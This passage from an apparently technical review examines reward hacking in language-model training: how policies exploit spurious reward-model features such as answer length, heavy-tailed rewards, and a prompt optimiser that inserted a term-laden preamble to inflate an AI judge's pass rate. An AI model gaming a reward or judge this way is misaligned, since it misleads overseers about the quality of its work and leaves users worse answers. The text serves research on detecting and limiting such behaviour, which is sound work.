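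To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a substitute for the true reward. They varied how many of the reward models' training comparisons used the policy's own answers rather than answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

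| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the compressed one was designed to separate accuracy from variance,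 so the exact values would not carry over to an ordinary collection of reward models.

A fast rise in learned reward does not guarantee a rise in true reward. In longer runs against a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward, because its accuracy was low. A reward model that gives large bonuses for a common proxy feature also has high variance and low accuracy.

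Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues prove this for policies with a separate logit for each output, and their experiments with Pythia and Llama models support it. For the same reason, the same frozen reward model can push two language models towards different features first, if different features vary most in their answers.

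### When a rare answer has the highest score

A head start matters less as pressure grows. In an example from Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a policy has three possible outputs for a prompt. Each has a true acceptability $q$ and a spurious score $s$, and the learned reward is $0.6q+0.4s$:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Learned reward |
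|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks good on the policy's own outputs. Its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different outputs. All of its mistakes are in pairs that include the third output, which is the worst of the three but scores highest.

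Best-of-$n$ returns the third output whenever it appears among the $n$ draws. The probability of this is $1-0.98^n$, which first exceeds one half at $n=35$. The KL-penalised optimum makes the third output more likely than the first only when $0.02\,e^{0.64\lambda}$ exceeds $0.49\,e^{0.62\lambda}$, which happens when $\lambda$ is above $\log(24.5)/0.02$, or about 160.

| Optimisation pressure | Probability of the third output | Average true acceptability |
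|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.743 |
| $n=4$ | 8% | 0.844 |
| $n=16$ | 28% | 0.762 |
| $n=35$ | 51% | 0.647 |
| $\lambda=29$ | 7% | 0.862 |
| $\lambda=100$ | 23% | 0.784 |
| $\lambda=160$ | 50% | 0.650 |

The main source of the gain in learned reward changes as optimisation pressure rises. At $n=4$, true acceptability contributes 0.061 points and the spurious score 0.001, so an analyst who measured shares there would find that 98% of the gain was real. At $n=35$, the spurious score contributes 0.136 and acceptability contributes −0.058, because the policy's outputs have become less acceptable.

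The two thresholds differ so much because best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores. Raising the third output's score to 4.62 would cut the threshold for $\lambda$ to 0.8, and lowering it to 0.621 would raise the threshold to about 3,200, but neither change would affect best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ is therefore more vulnerable than KL-penalised training to a small bonus on a rare proxy feature, but less vulnerable to a huge one. Once the second output's probability is close to zero, both methods only shift probability between the first and third outputs, and the policies at $n=35$ and $\lambda=160$ are almost identical.

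Ordinary gradient training would be slow to find the third output. If each output has its own logit, the initial gradient on the first is 19 times as large as on the third. The policy would give the first output almost every time long before the 0.02-point difference had much effect.

Continuous scores can produce the same reversal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-$n$ by comparing the highest scores of correct answers with the highest scores of incorrect ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. The reward model scores correct answers higher on average, so drawing two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 59%. But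 2.3% of incorrect answers score above 4, compared with 0.13% of correct ones, so with enough draws the highest-scoring answer is almost always incorrect.

*Tail Competition* also derives a criterion that uses only the scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples, for cases in which the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes its test of the upper tail as an audit that needs independent ground truth. Either such evidence or an assumption in its place is necessary, because the learned rewards in the three-output example would be the same if the third output were the best one.

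### Heavy tails

The rewards in these examples stay within a modest range. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where a few answers have enormous scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL bound, some policy has an expected reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference policy below that bound.

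The proof constructs the policy. It picks a high threshold $t$, raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, and leaves the relative probabilities of answers on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average score rises by at least about $c$, since a fraction $c/t$ of answers now score more than $t$. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log P(r>t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. With an exponential tail it does not. For $c=10$:

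| Probability of exceeding $t$ under the reference policy | Threshold $t$ | Probability after the change | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

In the second row, all but one answer in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore hardly changes, while the average learned reward rises by 15 points. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The gain is concentrated entirely on whatever feature marks the extreme answers, yet a sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no extreme answers.

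The theorem shows that a KL penalty doesn't rule out such policies, but not that training finds them. In the second row, the reference policy gives an answer above the threshold once in $10^{18}$ samples, so a method that reinforces only what it samples would have to reach such answers through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and consider it more likely that reward and divergence grow together.

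They also prove a reassuring counterpart for a learned reward that equals the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward at the KL-penalised optimum keeps rising as $\lambda$ increases. The earlier case of independent normal noise, where half of every gain in learned reward was a gain in true reward, is one example.

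Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models to find out which case applies. One model has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Since sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so much divergence.

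This is fair evidence that these two reward models are light-tailed on plausible text, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. However, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward fell under strong optimisation, which light-tailed, independent errors would prevent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true reward.

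An error can average zero at every level of true reward and still do damage. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero otherwise. Answers with very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of such answers tends to 0. The calculation gives 1 instead, because answers near the top of the noisy range need less luck to reach a given score. Either way, the average true reward stays bounded however high the score, whereas independent errors would have let it grow without limit. Proxy features create this kind of dependence when the reward model is much less reliable for one style of answer than for others.

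### Limits on best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ can't produce the policies in the heavy-tail proof. It picks one of $n$ draws from the reference policy, so it can make any kind of answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is under that policy. The policy in the second row of the table makes an extreme answer $10^{13}$ times as likely.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this protection into a bound. It assumes that the probability of a score further than $t$ from zero is at most $2e^{-(t/K)^\tau}$ for some constant $K$. Normal scores have $\tau=2$, exponential tails have $\tau=1$, and smaller values mean heavy tails. Under this assumption, the gain in learned reward from best-of-$n$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\tau}$, up to constants. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 multiplies this quantity by 1.6 for normal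 scores, 2.5 for exponential tails and 6.2 for $\tau=\tfrac12$. The normal case agrees with the limit of $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Tails like $t^{-3}$ are too heavy for the assumption, and with such tails the highest of $n$ scores grows like a power of $n$.

For training, Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the new policy. In the two heavy-tailed rows of the table, it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. Under their assumption about tails, any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in learned reward.

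Tests of the Rényi penalty had to use artificial heavy-tailed rewards, because common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In those tests, and in others that attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned and true rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

All of these bounds concern the learned reward. Even when its growth is capped, a bad answer can win narrowly, as the third output does at $n=35$, scoring only 0.02 more than the first.

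### Reward errors that do no harm

The standard accuracy test for reward models counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues argue that an error's effect depends on whether training would have moved probability to the answer in question. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the policy's starting average. Policy gradient training lowers the probability of such an answer, so it hardly matters whether it scores −0.5 or −0.9, unless the answer is really among the best. Errors on very improbable answers are also benign for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on such answers, training on either gives nearly the same policy up to a chosen time, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with time. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the score error is 1, then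 guaranteeing that the two policies stay within 0.01 of each other in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) until time 1 requires the misjudged answers to have a total starting probability below about one in a million. For time 2, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion.

Gans's example shows that this kind of error can be harmful. The third output would have little effect on early gradient training, but best-of-35 returns it more than half the time. The harm an error does depends on the optimiser and the amount of pressure as well as on the size of the error.

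Errors in a reward model can be beneficial because training on an accurate reward can stall on a mediocre answer. Suppose a prompt has one excellent output with a true reward of 1, one mediocre output with 0.8, and 79 bad outputs with −1. The mediocre output starts at 20% probability and each of the others at 1%, so the average reward is −0.62. If each output has its own logit, the gradient of the average reward is $0.20\times1.42=0.284$ for the mediocre output's logit and $0.01\times1.62=0.016$ for the excellent one's. The mediocre output's logit grows so much faster that the excellent output's probability falls at first, even though the reward is perfectly accurate. As the mediocre output's probability approaches 1, the reward variance approaches zero and learning almost stops.

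Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy would give the excellent output more probability than the mediocre one once $\lambda$ passed 15. Gradient training may take far longer to reach that point. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 would avoid the delay, because only the excellent output would then have an above-average score.

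Through the same mechanism, a reward model's error can do harm without producing an extreme score. If the reward model gives a mediocre reward to a common answer that is actually bad, such as a fluent answer that misses the question, the policy can stall there even though the reward model ranks a better answer higher. A common proxy feature can therefore delay training even when the reward model rewards another feature more.

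Shang and colleagues used this classification to build a looser accuracy measure, which does not penalise a misranking when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, with ArmoRM again as the true reward. The theory explains why accuracy is a poor guide, but the new measure is not a good replacement. It usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, although its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to pairs of improbable answers did not consistently help.

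The stalling result held up better in a direct test. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it might learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met them about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

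Starting frequency wasn't the only factor. In some cases with very unequal frequencies, partial credit taught both constraints quickly even though the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the two behaviours had depended on fully independent logits, the rarer one would eventually have risen under partial credit. Where partial credit failed, either the behaviours competed for probability or training ended before the rarer one had time to spread.

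## What training runs show about which features rise, and when

The models so far make different predictions about timing. In the staged models, a single feature supplies nearly all of the early gain and others join later. In the normal model, each feature's share of the gain stays the same throughout. Distinguishing between these patterns requires measuring several features at several points in a run. Comparing only the first and last policies can reveal concentration, but not whether it was stronger early on.

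### How much of the gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in a learned reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three tasks, each with its own reward model. WebGPT has long-form questions with human comparisons of answers, Stack has technical questions with preferences taken from upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

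To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average score before and after training within each bucket. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the gain at constant length. The rest of the gain comes from the shift to longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, ordinary training lengthened answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both before and after training. They therefore also trained with three times the KL penalty, which lowers $\lambda$ from 25 to 8.3.

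| Task | Correlation of score with length | Length's share of the gain, $\lambda=8.3$ | Length's share of the gain, $\lambda=25$ | Share predicted by the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 85% | 98% | 52% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 81% | 73% | 45% |

The predictions in the last column follow from the results for normal features and a linear reward. Write $\ell$ for length. The KL-penalised optimum raises average length by $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)$ and the average score by $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. Each extra token goes with $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ extra points, so length's share of the gain is

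$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

which is the squared correlation between length and score.

Length contributed more than this on all three tasks. One possible reason is that writing more raises the score on every prompt, whereas other improvements may require different changes for different prompts. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that the correlations describe the reference policy's answers to a single prompt. The results are closer to the model's other prediction, that the shares don't depend on $\lambda$. Tripling the pressure raised length's share on two tasks and lowered it on the third. The largest change was on WebGPT, where the lack of overlap makes the 98% figure unreliable.

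If no feature's contribution is negative, length's share also limits the effective number of features. For WebGPT at $\lambda=8.3$, that number is 1.34 if one other feature supplies the remaining 15% and 1.39 if very many tiny ones do. The range is 1.4 to 1.5 for RLCD and 2.0 to 5.3 for Stack. These figures treat length as one feature, but longer answers may also contain more facts or headings, and counting those separately would give higher numbers.

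Singhal and colleagues suggest that length contributed less on Stack because the answers there were already close to the maximum length. This fits the earlier account of ceilings, in which optimisation increases other features when one can rise no further. The results for WebGPT and RLCD are good evidence of concentration by the end of training, but they are little help in establishing its timing, because length could have contributed the same share at every step.

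### What a length-only reward changed

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scores only length, $1-|\ell/L-1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts per task. The table gives each method's win rate, with average length in brackets.

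| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned rewards, but the annotators' preference for long answers only partly explains this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from PPO trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else that the annotators valued. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the reference policy rarely produces, and so pushed the model towards fuller descriptions. Results on WebGPT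 and RLCD support this, as runs without the penalty produced longer answers that won less often.

Length accounts for all of the gain under this reward by construction, so $N=1$, but other features change too. The normal model allows for this because features correlated with length rise with it. However, it also predicts that PPO and best-of-$n$ move all the features in the same direction, and the gap between 56% and 48% suggests that they didn't.

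The annotators seem not to have valued some of the extra length. In another WebGPT run, Singhal and colleagues standardised the learned reward with a running mean and standard deviation, and answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO. The learned reward rose by 0.40 points instead of 0.70, but the annotators showed no detectable preference between the two sets of answers, choosing those from the standardised run 49% of the time.

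### Answers that doubled in length

Length still grows under more recent reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. A learned 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each answer. A sigmoid function then converted the difference between that score and a reference answer's score into a reward between 0 and 1. The KL penalty was weak, with $\beta=0.001$.

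Li and colleagues also tried a remedy that multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat r = r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the formula multiplies the reward, an answer whose reward is zero gains nothing by becoming shorter. Subtracting a length penalty instead would let a worthless answer gain as much from becoming shorter as a good one would. They chose the largest $\alpha$ at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length almost always kept an above-average rescaled reward.

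Two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers gave these results:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
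| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's Arena-Hard score, which is not corrected for length, by 19 points and lowered its length-corrected AlpacaEval score by 6. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the judge's bias towards long answers.

The doubling in length is weak evidence that length supplied most of the gain in learned reward, because the rescaled runs reached about the same learned reward with answers of nearly the original length. Either length added little to the score, or the policy found other features that added as much. Li and colleagues report only length and scores, so their results can't show which explanation is right, and they give no effective number of features.

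The strength of the remedy supports the same conclusion. In the chat runs $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the group average reduced its reward by only 0.13%. Such a small reduction can still matter in GRPO. If a group consists of two answers with equal rewards and different lengths, their rescaled rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The sigmoid squeezes high scores together near 1, so the length factor may have gained influence as the policy improved. This could explain why length in the rescaled runs first rose and then fell.

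Under ordinary GRPO, response length grew throughout training. This steady growth is consistent with every rewarded feature continuing to move in a fixed direction, but also with features changing in stages if length has no ceiling, so it isn't evidence for early concentration.

Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers, either. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, where a program checked the final answer. Ordinary GRPO shortened the model's answers from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 on AIME 2024 competition problems, but lengthened them from 3,994 to 5,006 on the easier MATH500 benchmark.

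### A single edit to a prompt

Prompt search, the method closest to greedy selection, produced the earlier case in which a judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the case, which comes from automated prompt optimisation in production. The system being optimised flags and explains contract violations, and a language model judge compares each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge is a prompted model, not a reward model trained on comparisons, but it also gives a learned score in place of the true reward.

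The optimiser, a second language model, added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the standard terms that the judge favoured. This preamble produced essentially all of the gain, and a single revision introduced it.

This is a clear example of greedy concentration, but the sample is small. The largest suite in which the judge scored explanations had 19 cases. If both percentages come from one such suite, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% can only be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the number of scored explanations must have changed between the two measurements. Wahi also chose the case for a catalogue of failures. The project ran about 50 iterations over ten suites, and the paper doesn't break down the gains from the other edits, so we don't know how often such jumps occurred.

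Another run looks more like genuine improvement. On a suite of 100 contracts, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held out. The similar gains make memorisation of particular cases less likely, but they don't rule out a shortcut that works on every case. Wahi points out in a later paper that testing on new inputs can miss such a shortcut if the same biased judge scores them.

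### Inside a model trained on checked answers

Concentration can also occur without a learned reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and appeared inside a box or an answer tag, and 0 otherwise. They saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600.

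To see what changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one dictionary on activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints and then freezes it, so feature 4974 is the same feature at every checkpoint. If each checkpoint had its own dictionary, the numbering would be arbitrary. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They measured each feature's drift between the first and last checkpoints from its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

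About ten features accounted for most of the visible change. Those that rose responded mainly to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of reasoning steps. Those that fell responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting text. The largest drift in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6.

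About 86% of the total amplification happened by step 50, mostly in formatting features. Features linked to reasoning changed later. Du and colleagues attribute the plateau that followed to the cosine decay of the learning rate. If the rate fell from its peak to zero over 600 steps, the first 50 steps contained only 17% of the total step size, so the decay alone doesn't explain why so much of the amplification happened early.

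The results suggest that formatting features rose before reasoning features, but they do not establish an order within the formatting group. The first checkpoint after the start is at step 50. Before then, one formatting feature may have risen first and the others followed, as in stagewise selection, or all of them may have risen together. The early change therefore does not by itself establish early concentration on a few features.

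Training may also have changed more than the ten or so features reported. The dictionary fails to account for 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations, so it could miss widespread small changes. By the last checkpoint, the overlap between the sets of active features before and after training had fallen to 72%, which suggests that many features outside the top ten changed a little. Which features changed most also depended on the algorithm. The overlap between GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, was 0.61 for the most suppressed features but only 0.28 for the most amplified.

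### Format and correctness

To test whether the amplified features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues steered the untrained model by adding the features' directions to its activations while it wrote. They scored each answer for correctness regardless of format, for use of the required format, and for the combination of the two, which the training reward measured.

| Model | Correct | Required format | Both |
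|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| After 600 steps | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |
| Steered, without training | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| Before training, second evaluation | 30.0% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 98.3% | 40.8% |

Steering reproduced the effect of the short run, but steering in random directions did not. Du and colleagues report that steering recovered about 80% of the gain from training, although in these figures the steered model scores slightly higher than the trained one. The steered figures are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best of four strengths on the same test. At twice that strength, the model got almost nothing right.

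As in the earlier example of boxed answers, the reward is roughly the share of correct answers times the share in the right format, so each feature's share of the gain depends on which is counted first. In the short run, format accounts for 87% of the gain if counted first and 98% if counted second, so the effective number of features is 1.28 or 1.04. After the longer run, format accounts for 71% if counted first and 97% if counted second, and the effective number is 1.70 or 1.07. The gain therefore became less concentrated in either order, as a staged model predicts when the first feature approaches its ceiling.

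These figures fit a broad, simultaneous change about as well as a change in stages. In the short run, the log-odds of using the right format rose by 2.4 and the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.16, a ratio of 15 to 1. In the longer run they rose by 6.2 and 0.48, a ratio of 13 to 1. Both could have risen in fixed proportion throughout, with correctness contributing more of the later gain only because nearly all answers already used the right format. The short run's rise in correctness is well within sampling error, so the first ratio is very uncertain. The order in which the internal features changed is better evidence for stages than these accuracy figures.

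The untrained model could already produce much of what training amplified. Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untrained model, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct. This is consistent with the earlier argument that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that the policy already samples fairly often.

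A list of the features that drift most can miss features that matter for the true reward. Du and colleagues identified a separate set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model cut its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparison set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training.

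Concentration was extreme in one heavily trained version with a rule-checked reward. It learned to give only the tagged answer to the training problems, which cut its answers from 205 tokens to 9, while its reward stayed high. On other problems it still wrote solutions of normal length.

### A gridworld in which learning comes in stages

The clearest stages appear in a much simpler setting. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid by the shortest path. The reward came from the rules of the environment, not from a reward model. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

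The agent went through three phases. At first it moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way when it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The changes between phases were abrupt and came with sharp drops in regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible.

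Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how precisely the network's weights must be set for the policy to perform as it does. For an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ episodes, the total probability of the weights around a policy with regret $G$ and coefficient $c$ is roughly proportional to

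$$e^{-(nG + c\log n)}$$

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term as the amount of experience, $n$, increases, so simple policies are more probable early and accurate ones later, and the switch between them is sudden. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.3 and a complexity coefficient of 2, and a complex one has a regret of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10. At $n=100$ the simple policy is about 20 million times as probable as the complex one. The two are equally probable at about $n=215$, and by $n=300$ the complex policy is nearly 2 million times as probable as the simple one.

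Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so the theory only suggests what to expect. In the experiment, the estimated coefficient did rise sharply whenever regret fell. This supports the view that the policy learns in stages, first a crude proxy (the corner) and then the real target, because a policy that improved evenly in every respect would not produce such steps. But the evidence comes from one small environment, whose designers placed the cheese to make a simple shortcut useful. A language model also has far more behaviours that could change at once.

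The agent stopped using the shortcut of heading for the corner because the reward was accurate. Whenever the cheese was elsewhere, going to the corner lost reward, and that loss drove further learning, much as the residual does in stagewise regression. A frozen reward model that rewarded reaching the corner would not have provided this training signal.

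## What happens when a favoured feature is penalised or the reward is retrained

Developers who find that a policy pads its answers can edit the reward by hand, for example by subtracting a penalty for length, or they can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. An edit leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, whereas retraining can change every weight in the reward model.

### Striking out the first choice

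Greedy selection shows how one proxy feature can replace another. In the earlier example, quality is accuracy plus clarity, $x_1+x_2$, and the polish of the layout mixes both with an independent taste for formatting, $d$. Now add a confident tone,

$$t=\frac{x_1+x_2+e}{\sqrt3}$$

where $e$ is independent noise with variance one. Polish and tone each have an inner product of 1.155 with quality. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of polish. Once the model has fitted polish, tone's inner product with the residual is only 0.385, because polish already accounts for most of what tone could explain. A model that stops after one feature gives tone no weight.

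If a developer removes polish from the list and runs the selection again, tone's inner product returns to 1.155 and the algorithm selects it first. The new one-feature model predicts quality exactly as well as the old one, but it rewards $e$ instead of $d$. The replacement doesn't have to be spurious, though. If tone were also off the list, the algorithm would select accuracy and then clarity, and recover quality exactly.

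Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar result from image classification, where the model also refits after losing a feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that training a classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on another.

A frozen reward model doesn't refit when a feature is penalised. Subtracting $w_1\phi_1$ from the score sets the weight on feature 1 to zero, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that every other weight stays unchanged. If optimisation then concentrates on another feature, the optimiser must be responsible for the shift.

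Whether that happens depends on what limits the optimiser. In the normal model with a KL penalty, the features drift by $\lambda\Sigma w$. If both features have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, removing feature 1 therefore changes the drift of feature 2 by $-\lambda\rho w_1$. Suppose length has a weight of 1 and tone a weight of 0.2, and the developer removes length from the reward. The table gives the drift in tone before and after:

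| Correlation of length and tone | KL penalty, $\lambda=1$ | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 1.25 → 1.77 |
| 0 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.35 → 1.77 |
| −0.6 | −0.40 → 0.20 | −0.79 → 1.77 |

When length is removed from the reward, tone rises under the KL penalty only if the two are negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, tone falls back, because it had been rising partly as a result of length. Best-of-16 picks the top-scoring answer however small the differences in score are, so without length it selects entirely on tone. With best-of-16, the greedy comparison holds for every correlation in the table.

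Many training runs fall between the two columns because they standardise the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation multiplies the effective $\beta$ by that standard deviation. Removing a feature that supplied most of the variation therefore lowers the effective $\beta$ and raises the pressure on the remaining features. GRPO also standardises rewards, so it should behave similarly.

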